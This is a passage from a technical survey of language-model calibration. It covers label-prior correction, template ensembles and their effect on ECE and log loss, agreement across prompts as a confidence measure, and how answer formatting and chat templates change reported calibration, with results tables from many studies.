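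When they used labeled examples to fit $\alpha$ as well as the constants, the results improved again, more clearly in log loss than in accuracy. Changing $\alpha$ equally for all labels can't change the answer by itself, so one would expect this pattern if GPT-2 XL had the wrong confidence as well as the wrong prior. The evidence is weaker for today's models, which are usually overconfident, while these small older models often gave nearly even probabilities.

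### A prior for each prompt

When every test input has its own demonstrations, the label prior also varies by input. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* estimates this prior from the model's predictions on the demonstrations, which CalibFormer also uses. The surprise of a demonstration is $-\log P(y_j \mid x_j, C_{j-1})$, where $C_{j-1}$ contains the earlier demonstrations, so a label has high surprise if the model gave it a low probability. In tests on four two-class datasets, adding a more surprising "positive" example shifted the model's prior further toward the positive class.

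The method feeds these values to a small recurrent network, which processes them in order and outputs a constant to add to each label's log-probability. In the formula above, the method computes a new $\beta_y$ for every prompt and keeps $\alpha = 1$.

With three demonstrations chosen by word overlap, it raised average accuracy over eight tests from 74.1% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Contextual calibration, with a separate estimate for each prompt, lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to 72.8%. So whether a prior correction helps can depend on the choice of demonstrations, even when the correction takes account of them.

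The paper reports no ECE or log loss. The network is trained to minimize log loss on labeled examples, which rewards good probabilities, but it can only add constants, so it can't lower the model's confidence on every input. Its corrections were close to those of batch calibration, and the two were almost linearly related on RTE ($R^2 = 0.977$). Dhar and colleagues could not include the network in their comparison because it needs a fixed number of classes.

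### When the classes are unequal

Most prior corrections assume that classes are equally common, and when they aren't, ECE can miss the resulting damage. In a version of the film review example where 80% of reviews are favourable, a model with exactly correct probabilities gives "Positive" 0.94 for reviews that sound favourable and 0.50 for the others. Correcting to a uniform prior switches its answer on the others to "Negative" and changes its confidence to 0.80 on every review. Accuracy is also 80%, so ECE is zero, even though "Positive" answers are right 94% of the time and "Negative" answers only 50%. Log loss does rise, from 0.374 to 0.500.

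In TREC, 28% of the questions ask for a description and 2% for an abbreviation. Estienne and colleagues found that supplying the true frequencies worked better than assuming equal ones when there were enough labeled examples to estimate them. With only 40 examples, the estimates were so poor that assuming equal frequencies worked better on most tests.

### Finding out which error a model has

A researcher with some labeled examples can separate label bias from overconfidence. Estienne and colleagues prove that the constants that minimize log loss make the average probability of each label equal to its share of the examples. The biased model above gives "Positive" 0.78 on average when half the reviews are favourable, so it needs a prior correction. The biased and overconfident model averages 0.54, which is nearly right, so most of its error must have another source. Fitting $\alpha$ shows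 that the source is overconfidence, because the fitted value is 1/3 and a model that weighs the evidence correctly would have a value near 1.

Bhatt and Ivanova defend removing label bias even when accuracy doesn't rise, because an evaluator can then rule out the bias as a cause of the remaining mistakes. Similarly, if the model's average predicted probabilities match the class shares and the ECE is still high, better estimates of the prior won't lower it.

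Sometimes the fitted $\alpha$ is negative, meaning the model's evidence points the wrong way. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* describes a two-class model that is right 30% of the time. Moving the cut-off raises its accuracy only to 50%, but also reversing the direction raises it to 80%. The paper's method fits a slope and a constant for each class using only the demonstrations, by predicting some of them from the others. On SST-5, with eight demonstrations, this raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 25% to 44%, mainly through a negative slope. A slope fitted to so few examples can easily be wrong, so the method limits how far the fit can depart from the model's own predictions.

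## Prompt ensembles and template averaging

Prior correction and temperature scaling both adjust the probabilities that a model gives with one prompt. A template ensemble runs the model on the same input in several templates and averages the probabilities. For the review "Amazing.", one template might read "text: Amazing. sentiment:" and another "input: Amazing. All in all". With $t_k$ for the $k$-th of $N$ templates, the averaged probability of label $y$ is

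$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P(y \mid x, t_k)$$

If the first template gives "Positive" 0.95 and the second gives it 0.55, the ensemble gives it 0.75.

Unlike template averaging, sampling many replies to one prompt only estimates the probabilities that prompt gives. A thousand replies to the first template would contain about 950 "Positive" answers, but even a million would not show that the second template gives 0.55. Averaging over a complete set of shifts in option order cancels an additive position bias exactly, but there is no complete set of templates, so averaging over templates may not cancel errors caused by wording. An ensemble of different models combines models that were trained separately, so their mistakes may overlap less than those of one model under different wordings.

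### What averaging guarantees

Log loss, the negative logarithm of the right label's probability, is convex (its curve bends upward), so by Jensen's inequality the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. With $p_k$ for the probability that template $k$ gives the right label:

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} \big(-\log p_k\big)$$

The two sides are equal only if every template gives the right label the same probability. In the example, the losses are:

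| True label | Template at 0.95 | Template at 0.55 | Average of the two losses | Ensemble at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.051 | 0.598 | 0.325 | 0.288 |
| Negative | 2.996 | 0.799 | 1.897 | 1.386 |

The ensemble beats the average template in both rows, but in each row one template beats the ensemble. Using the best template alone would work better, but finding it usually takes labeled examples.

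For the Brier score, the gain has an exact formula. With $o$ equal to 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$(\bar{p} - o)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k (p_k - o)^2 - V, \qquad V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k (p_k - \bar{p})^2$$

$V$ is the variance of the templates' probabilities, which is 0.04 in the example whichever label is right. The more the templates disagree, the more the ensemble improves on its average member. Neither result covers accuracy or ECE, both of which can get worse.

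An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its templates, and it is lower whenever they predict different answers. If two templates give "Positive" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, both predict "Positive", and the ensemble's confidence is their average, 0.75. If the second template instead gave "Positive" 0.30, it would predict "Negative" with 0.70 confidence. The templates' average confidence would then be 0.825, but the ensemble's would be only 0.625. This reduction helps calibrate an overconfident model, especially if its templates disagree most on the inputs it gets wrong.

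### When averaging makes a model underconfident

Weather forecasters also combine probabilities. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) state in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are not extreme enough.

Suppose half of a set of film reviews are favourable, and two templates lead a model to rely on different parts of each review. Each template gives the right label a probability of 0.80 on 80% of the reviews and 0.20 on the rest, so each is calibrated. Their errors are independent. When both templates favour the same label, averaging their probabilities gives that label 0.80, but the right probability is 0.94, because two independent pieces of evidence at 4 to 1 combine to give odds of 16 to 1. When they favour different labels, the average is 0.50, which is correct. The ensemble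 is therefore underconfident on the 68% of reviews where the templates agree and calibrated on the rest.

The table compares this case with others in which every template is also right 80% of the time:

| Templates | Confidence of each | Errors | ECE of one template | ECE of the ensemble | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 80% | Independent | 0 | 0.096 | 80% |
| Two | 95% | Independent | 0.150 | 0.006 | 80% |
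| Five | 95% | Independent | 0.150 | 0.159 | 94% |
| Any number | 95% | Identical | 0.150 | 0.150 | 80% |

In the first row, averaging lowers the log loss from 0.500 to 0.429 but raises the ECE. In the third row, five templates make the ensemble far more accurate, but its average confidence is only 78%. Adding templates can therefore make an overconfident model calibrated and then underconfident.

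Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived a formula for this effect. For two classes, they take the Brier score and subtract the average of $p(1-p)$, which is the Brier score a forecast would get if its probabilities were right. The difference, called the deviation from calibration (DC), is zero for a calibrated forecast, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. With equal weights, and with $V$ averaged over all inputs, the formula becomes

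$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \mathrm{DC}(p_k) - 2V$$

In the second row of the table, each template has a DC of 0.135 and disagreement subtracts 0.130, leaving 0.005. With five templates, disagreement subtracts 0.207 and the DC falls to −0.072.

Ensembles of separately trained neural networks have shown the same problem. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used them to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. The individual networks were well calibrated, but the ensembles had a worse ECE than almost all of their members because averaging improved accuracy without a matching rise in confidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) showed, in theory and on image classifiers, that calibrating each member first does not prevent this. Rahaman and Thiery instead average first and then fit one temperature to the average. When training data was scarce,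 this could halve the ECE of an ordinary ensemble.

The same mathematics applies to templates. Instruction-tuned language models are often overconfident, so averaging their predictions over a few templates should usually improve calibration. However, an ensemble that has improved accuracy may still need a temperature below 1 to raise its confidence.

### Accuracy

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) introduced the term "template ensemble" in *Mind Your Format*. They tested 21 models with up to 70 billion parameters on four classification tests. They built templates by combining different wordings for the input and the label with different separators, which gave 216 templates for the SST-2 film reviews. Good templates rarely carried over from one model to another. The lists of ten best templates overlapped by more than half for only a few pairs of models, where overlap is the number of templates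 on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

Their ensembles averaged the label probabilities over five random templates. Choosing the most common answer instead worked badly on tests with many classes. These are accuracies on SST-2 with two demonstrations, in percent, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Model | One template | Five templates | One template, contextual calibration | Five templates, contextual calibration |
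|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 65 ± 17 | 74 ± 7 | 71 ± 17 | 89 ± 1 |
| Falcon 7B | 77 ± 16 | 81 ± 0 | 79 ± 15 | 93 ± 2 |
| Falcon 40B | 79 ± 17 | 93 ± 1 | 87 ± 13 | 95 ± 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 79 ± 17 | 85 ± 9 | 88 ± 9 | 93 ± 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 ± 14 | 95 ± 1 | 88 ± 13 | 94 ± 3 |

Ensembles raised average accuracy for every model and usually made it much less dependent on the choice of templates. Voronov and colleagues did not measure ECE, so these results can't show whether the ensembles' confidence matched their accuracy.

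A year later, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared robustness methods in *When Punctuation Matters* and found a less favourable result for template ensembles. They tested eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks, varying details such as capital letters, separators and the style of option labels. They measured the spread, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy over ten formats. Template ensembles significantly reduced the spread for four of the eight but lowered accuracy. Batch calibration reduced the spread for six models and raised accuracy for all eight.

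Seleznyov and colleagues found that one format in an ensemble sometimes did badly and lowered the average. A single template can do this if it is confident enough in a wrong answer. If four templates give the right label a probability of 0.60 and a fifth gives it 0.02, the average is 0.484 and the ensemble answers wrongly, although four of its five members are right.

Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. Voronov and colleagues compared ensembles with the mean accuracy of single templates, which bad templates pull down, while Seleznyov and colleagues used the median, which a few bad formats hardly affect. The newer models also had less to gain from ensembling because their results varied less across formats. When Seleznyov and colleagues compared option probabilities, the standard deviation across formats was 1.5 to 4.5 points, versus 14 to 17 points for the uncorrected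 single templates in the table above.

Batch calibration's lead depended on balanced classes. When Seleznyov and colleagues resampled each task so that one class made up 90% of the examples, batch calibration's average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2. Template ensembles, which make no assumption about how common each class is, improved slightly from 3.5 to 3.3.

For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues replaced the average with a majority vote. This reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases, and in nine of them by at least 44%. A vote counts each template's prediction equally, whatever its confidence, so one extreme prediction can't outweigh four others.

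Another defence is to weight the templates. *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Tonolini, Massiah and colleagues, 2024) learns a weight for each prompt from labeled examples. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) extends the method to models that judge images and makes the weights depend on the kind of image. A weighted average is still linear, so Ranjan and Gneiting's result applies to it too.

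### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Rewording a question can also show which answers to doubt. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a fixed number of replies is more informative when drawn from several paraphrases of a question or from just one. One paraphrase of "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" was "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?". They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used the variance of these lists to measure uncertainty.

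They used 1,000 questions from each of two tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The table gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by this uncertainty:

| Model and test | 12 replies to one wording | Two replies to each of six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
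| Llama 2 7B Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B pretrained, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B pretrained, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

The paraphrases helped GPT-3.5 and the chat model but hardly changed the results for the pretrained model. In a related test on GPT-3.5, paraphrasing and raising the temperature both improved the AUC, but only raising the temperature lowered accuracy.

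Cox and colleagues call the AUC "calibration", but their uncertainty score is a variance, not a probability, so its ECE can't be computed directly. Using the score as a confidence would first require fitting a function from variance to accuracy.

### Expected calibration error

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, proposed prompt ensembles to improve calibration. They paraphrased templates and changed the order of the options, and reported significant improvements for instruction-tuned models. But *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* notes that Jiang et al. also found that fitting a temperature to individual prompts for each dataset could give a lower ECE than the uncorrected ensemble.

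The same 2026 study includes the most demanding evaluation of template averaging. For seven models on two image-safety tests, the researchers averaged the renormalized probabilities over 15 rewordings and compared the result with the best single prompt, chosen using the test's own answers. The average had a lower log loss in 13 of the 14 combinations and a lower ECE in 10.

This win over the best prompt occurred because every combination started out severely overconfident, so lowering confidence was bound to help. The prompt with the median log loss was on average 17.5 to 33.7 points more confident than accurate. Jensen's inequality alone does not guarantee a win over the best prompt.

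Even after averaging, five of the seven models had a worse log loss on the second test, HoliSafe-Bench, than a baseline that predicted 0.403 for every image. That number is the share of unsafe images in the first test's training data. The baseline also had a lower average ECE than the ensemble on both tests, but it can't tell safe images from unsafe ones (AUC 0.5, against 0.731 for the ensemble).

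There is less text-only evidence. *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing* (2023) averaged predictions over automatic rewordings of factual prompts. This improved calibration, but accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. The paper identifies producing good rewordings as the main difficulty.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tests prompt averaging in robot control. The models received camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the coffee cup", and chose a robot's movements. The confidence was the average probability of the tokens that encoded the first movement, and the outcome was whether the whole task succeeded in simulation. Zollo and Zemel averaged the confidence over 20 rewordings of each instruction, but the robot always followed the original instruction, so the averaging couldn't change accuracy.

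ECE fell in five of six combinations of model and task set, by up to roughly 40% for the OpenVLA model, and rose slightly in the sixth. Log loss fell in all six. The improvement was generally larger for ECE than for the Brier score or log loss.

Unlike a template ensemble, this method averages the model's confidence in whichever movement it chooses under each rewording. If two rewordings led to different movements, each with 95% confidence, the average would be 95%, whereas a template ensemble would give each movement about 50%. The lower ECE therefore came from the confidence levels under the rewordings, not directly from disagreement about the movement.

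### Agreement between prompts as confidence

A researcher without access to probabilities can still count how many prompts lead to the same answer. If prompt $k$ produces answer $y^{(k)}$ and $\hat{y}$ is the most common answer over $K$ prompts, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[y^{(k)} = \hat{y}\big]$$

In the opening example, both templates favour "Positive", so the agreement is 1.00 although the averaged probability is 0.75. With two possible answers and five prompts, confidence measured by agreement can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0.

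*Strength in Numbers* (2023) tested confidence based on agreement across prompts on ten multiple-choice tests with T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3, and found it better calibrated than the probability of the answer to a single prompt. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, August 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about newer models. The study asked 12 instruction-tuned models whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair of variables in six published causal graphs. The five prompts ranged from the variables' names alone to definitions, worked examples and written reasoning.

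These are the averages for the five larger models. The calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so 0.016 corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points.

| Source of confidence | Squared calibration error | Brier score | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across five prompts | 0.016 | 0.127 | 0.772 | 82.0% |
| Agreement across five models | 0.024 | 0.139 | 0.704 | 82.2% |
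| Confidence stated by the model | 0.205 | 0.320 | 0.448 | 79.4% |
| Renormalized probability | 0.217 | 0.346 | 0.582 | 62.0% |

Agreement had much lower errors than renormalized probability, partly because the two methods chose different answers. The majority answer was right 20 percentage points more often than the answer with the higher renormalized probability, which often had a confidence close to 1. For the seven smaller models, agreement across models had a lower error than agreement across prompts (0.019 against 0.038).

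Kumar and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for agreement after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is little evidence either way, because with six graphs the smallest p-value their test can produce is 0.031, and correcting for the six possible pairs among four sources raises it to 0.1875, the lowest value they report. Even if agreement had done better on every graph, the result would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

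The stronger reason for caution is that the reliability of agreement between prompts varied across models and graphs. Kumar and colleagues advise treating agreement as a sign of stability, not as a calibrated probability. Agreement was still useful as a filter, since keeping only the causal links that at least four of the five prompts supported raised the share of correct links from 25.0% to 33.1%.

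### How many templates are enough

An ensemble of $N$ templates needs $N$ model runs per input. The Brier score formula predicts how quickly the benefit levels off. If the templates are a random sample from a large pool, the expected variance among them is $1 - 1/N$ times the variance in the whole pool. Two templates therefore give half the gain available from an unlimited number, and five give 80%.

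The safety study measured the gain in log loss for every possible subset of its 15 prompts. The table compares the typical subset with the Brier formula, and takes the gain from all 15 as 100%:

| Templates | Gain in Brier score, from the formula | Gain in log loss, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 71% | 60% |
| Five | 86% | 76% |
| Seven | 92% | 83% |

Log loss levels off more slowly, perhaps because it penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily and each additional template makes them less extreme. Voronov and colleagues found that accuracy usually peaked at four or five templates, and that smaller ensembles could do worse than a single template if they included a bad one.

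### Errors that all templates share

Averaging over more templates does not remove an error that they all share. Suppose the right probability of "Positive" for a review is 0.50, but a model favours that word so strongly that three templates give it 0.80, 0.86 and 0.90. The average is 0.85, and adding similar templates would not bring it near 0.50. The close agreement between templates would also make this wrong estimate look reliable.

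Falcon 1B's results on SST-2 fit this account. Averaging five templates raised its accuracy from 65% to 74%, and dividing out each template's label prior before averaging raised it to 89%. In the causal study, the models tended to claim too many direct causes across prompts, and recall exceeded precision in 305 of 360 combinations of model, graph and prompt.

A more varied ensemble can cancel more of these errors. Changing the label words or the option order, as Jiang, Ruan and colleagues did with option order, makes a model's preference for a label word or position favor different answers in different prompts, so averaging can reduce its effect. Rewording only the instruction leaves that preference unchanged.

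Labeled examples can correct a shared error directly. The safety study fitted a correction to the 15-prompt average on labeled images from the first test, UnsafeBench. It also searched for the single prompt and correction that worked best together, which needs only one run per image afterwards. These are averages over the seven models:

| Method | Runs per image | Log loss, UnsafeBench | ECE, UnsafeBench | Log loss, HoliSafe-Bench | ECE, HoliSafe-Bench |
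|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, uncorrected | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| Best single prompt, corrected | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
| Average, corrected | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |

On new images from UnsafeBench, the corrected single prompt had a lower log loss than the corrected average for all seven models, while using one prompt instead of 15. On HoliSafe-Bench, without any refitting, the corrected average was better for six of the seven. A prompt chosen on one set of images may work well partly because it suits that set, and averaging over several prompts reduces this dependence.

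## How much reported calibration varies with format and chat template

"This model is well calibrated" can mean that it is well calibrated under any sensible prompt, with the one prompt the researchers used, or over a range of prompts. A published ECE usually comes from one prompt, so on its own it supports only a claim about the model with that prompt.

When researchers test several prompts, the reported ECE can depend on how they combine the results. Suppose a model is 80% confident in every answer and is right 70% of the time with one prompt and 90% with another. Each prompt has an ECE of 10%, so the average is 10%. If the researchers pool all the answers before binning them, the accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero.

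### The format behind an early good result

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the questions were "provided in the right format", with lettered options. Calibration was worse in the default format of BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, which puts "choice:" before each option and requires the model to write out the whole answer.

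They also replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 examples did not help.

Including "none of the above" changes the task as well as the layout, because the model has to judge whether each of the other options is wrong instead of only weighing them against each other. But when Kadavath and colleagues showed the 52-billion-parameter model a single proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false, its probabilities were well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Its trouble with "none of the above" therefore probably came at least partly from a bias against that option.

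The true/false format also gave poorly calibrated probabilities when the models judged their own answers without any examples in the prompt. The probability of "True" was usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated.

### A space before the answer

In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a space in front, is token 423. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so the text "Answer: D" is split into "Answer", ":" and " D".

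A researcher can end the prompt at the colon and read the probabilities of " A" to " D" (called "joined space" below), or add a space after the colon and read the probabilities of "A" to "D" ("separate space"). The finished text looks the same either way, and published studies use both methods.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two on 15 open models and the 14,042 test questions of MMLU. They renormalized over the four letters, counted only the top option and used ten equal-width bins. These are some of the results without examples in the prompt, in percent (an ECE of 1% is 0.01 on the scale used earlier):

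| Model | Accuracy, separate space | Accuracy, joined space | ECE, separate space | ECE, joined space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | 24.39 | 12.00 | 4.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.38 | 70.99 | 2.88 | 3.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.16 | 76.64 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
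| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 57.43 | 57.77 | 20.34 | 20.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |

The joined space gave higher accuracy than a separate space for all 15 models and a lower ECE for 12. With the joined space, Qwen 2.5 72B replaced instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B as the most accurate model, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from seventh to first by ECE.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend the joined space based on their results, though there was a reasonable case for either method before the experiment. A separate space lets the model answer with the same letter token that appears in the option list, where each letter begins a line and so has no space before it. A joined space matches how the tokenizer would split the finished text, so it should be closer to the training data.

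The space made no difference for Llama 3.1 8B when the options had numbers instead of letters, because its tokenizer always splits " 1" into a space and a "1". Instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of about 20% with or without the space, so its poor calibration has another cause.

Small differences in this table can be due to chance. If a model's answers spread evenly over eight bins, each bin has about 1,750 questions, and the standard error of a bin's accuracy is 1.1 percentage points when that accuracy is 70%. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then typically get an ECE slightly under 1%. Five models had an ECE below 1% with a joined space, so their order is weak evidence of which is better calibrated.

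The effect also depended on the rest of the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompt | Accuracy, separate space | Accuracy, joined space | ECE, separate space | ECE, joined space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Letters in parentheses | 62.07 | 64.18 | 1.92 | 1.07 |
| Options before the question | 44.52 | 48.02 | 6.82 | 2.74 |
| Five examples | 63.90 | 65.78 | 2.24 | 0.37 |
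| Step-by-step reasoning | 69.64 | 70.11 | 6.36 | 3.75 |

One model's ECE ranged from 0.37% to 6.82% on the same questions, depending on the prompt. The step-by-step reasoning prompt had the highest accuracy but also one of the highest ECEs.

On five other tests, the joined space usually lowered the ECE, but it raised the ECE from 7.9% to 9.0% for Llama 2 7B on ARC-Easy. The largest change in accuracy was a gain of 11.7 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text reports this gain on HellaSwag, but its full results list it under TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

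### Where the passage stands

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested how the position of the passage affects accuracy on four multiple-choice reading tests, using 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, 54.5% when it came after them, and 52.8% when it was left out, so the models made almost no use of a passage that came last.

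Ok and Lee attribute this to the models processing text from left to right. If the options come before the passage, the model processes them without any information from the passage and can compare the two only at the end of the prompt.

Several experiments support this. Accuracy in the better order fell by 26.8 points when Ok and Lee blocked the options from drawing on the passage. Accuracy in the worse order rose by 8.2 points when they repeated the options after the passage. Flan-T5 models, which read the whole prompt in both directions, lost only 2.3 points when the passage came last. Unfamiliarity with the worse order explains little of the gap, since five examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The gap was also about the same for pretrained models (14.7 points) and instruction-tuned ones (14.1).

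Ok and Lee measured only accuracy, so the closest evidence on calibration comes from the prompt above that puts the options before the question. Based on the ECEs, with a joined space, the average confidence of Llama 3.1 8B was at least 63.4% in the original order and at most 50.8% with the options first. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points and confidence by at least 12.6, so the drop in confidence matched most of the drop in accuracy. An instruction-tuned model might not lower its confidence as appropriately when its accuracy falls.

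### The chat template's share of the error

Instruction-tuned models are usually worse calibrated than their pretrained versions, but researchers normally test them with a chat template and the pretrained versions without one. The template could be causing some of the difference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effects of instruction tuning and the template by also running the instruction-tuned models without a template. The table gives the ECEs on MMLU, in percent, and its last column gives the share of the total rise caused by the template.

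| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, template | Template's share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.64 | 11.76 | 16.66 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.72 | 7.96 | 10.87 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.25 | 23.95 | 24.15 | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.97 | 11.34 | 13.73 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.19 | 38.35 | 42.14 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.28 | 22.26 | 24.53 | 16% |

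On average, instruction tuning added 13.1 points and the template another 2.7, but these effects varied widely across models. The template accounts for about half of the rise in the two Llama models and almost none of it in Qwen3 4B, while Gemma 3 4B alone contributes two fifths of the average effect of tuning.

The prompts with a template also had a slightly different instruction, so the effect attributed to the template includes the effect of that wording. The study probably used only 285 questions, since 15 of the 18 accuracies in its results are exact multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 2% by chance. The template's effect on any one model is therefore uncertain, although it raised the ECE of all six.

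The two studies share two authors and a test, yet they give very different figures for pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Its ECE is 0.50% or 2.58% in 2025, depending on the space, and 6.64% in 2026. The 2026 study counts the probabilities of all four options, not just the top one, but this should have made the figure smaller. Suppose a model gives one option 70% and the others 10% each, and its top option is right half the time:

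| Options counted | Gap for the top option | Gap for each other option | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top option only | 20 points | | 20% |
| All four | 20 points, a quarter of the weight | 6.7 points, three quarters of the weight | 10% |

Kadavath and colleagues note that counting only the top option gives a larger ECE. The higher figure in 2026 must therefore come from something else, perhaps the smaller sample or the prompt wording.

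A chat template also marks who wrote each part of a conversation, and the 2026 study found that this affects a model's confidence. The researchers showed each model a question with an answer, placed either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, the models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by 15.8 points when they judged it true or false, 18.1 when they stated a percentage and 26.8 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias.

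The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This lowered the average ECE by 9.8 to 26.1 points, depending on how they asked for the confidence. But in this experiment they presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and the average confidence should have been 25%. The models' average confidence was far higher whether the answer was presented as the user's or as their own, so anything that lowered it would have lowered the ECE. When the models answered open questions, the benefit was smaller but still present in most cases.

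The chat template's effect also depends on how the model is asked for its confidence. When six instruction-tuned models judged answers true or false, applying the template raised ECE for three of them and lowered it for the other three.

### Answering with a letter or with a number

A model can also state a probability as a number. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, compared the two methods on questions whose answers the model could not know for certain. The model had to use ten facts about a person from US census data, such as age and occupation, to estimate the chance that the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

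In the lettered version, A and B stood for incomes below and above $50,000, and the researchers renormalized the model's probabilities over the two letters and averaged over both option orders. In the numeric version, they asked for a probability, started the reply with "0." and took the most probable digits. ECE here measures the gap between the estimated probability of a high income and the share of people who had one, and a higher AUC means the estimates rank people better by how likely they are to have a high income.

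| Model | ECE, letters | ECE, number | AUC, letters | AUC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, instruction-tuned | 24% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 21% | 11% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, pretrained | 17% | 13% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 27% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained | 20% | 27% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Yi 34B, instruction-tuned | 19% | 22% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
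| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 63% | 28% | 0.73 | 0.50 |

For most instruction-tuned models, numeric estimates lowered the ECE but slightly worsened the ranking. In the most extreme case, Gemma 2B's ECE fell by more than half, but its numeric estimates ranked people no better than chance. Yi 34B got worse on both measures, and the results for pretrained models were mixed.

Cruz and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models put their letter probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when the facts in the prompt could not justify it, such as when the prompt gave only a person's place of birth and race. The models were less overconfident when they stated a number.

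The format can also determine whether instruction tuning seems to help or harm calibration. Of the eight pairs of models that Cruz and colleagues tested, the instruction-tuned version had the higher ECE in six pairs with letters but only four with numbers. Switching from letters to numbers reversed which version was better calibrated in six pairs.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't always improve calibration. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small instruction-tuned models how confident they were in their answers to MMLU-Pro. The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and its ECE was much higher than that of letter probabilities (62.5% versus 8.5% for Llama-3.2-3B). On easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than letter probabilities and sometimes worse.

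The studies may disagree because they asked different questions. Cruz and colleagues asked about a person in a survey, while Karmakar and Chatterjee asked each model about its own answer, and the bias toward its own replies could raise its confidence.

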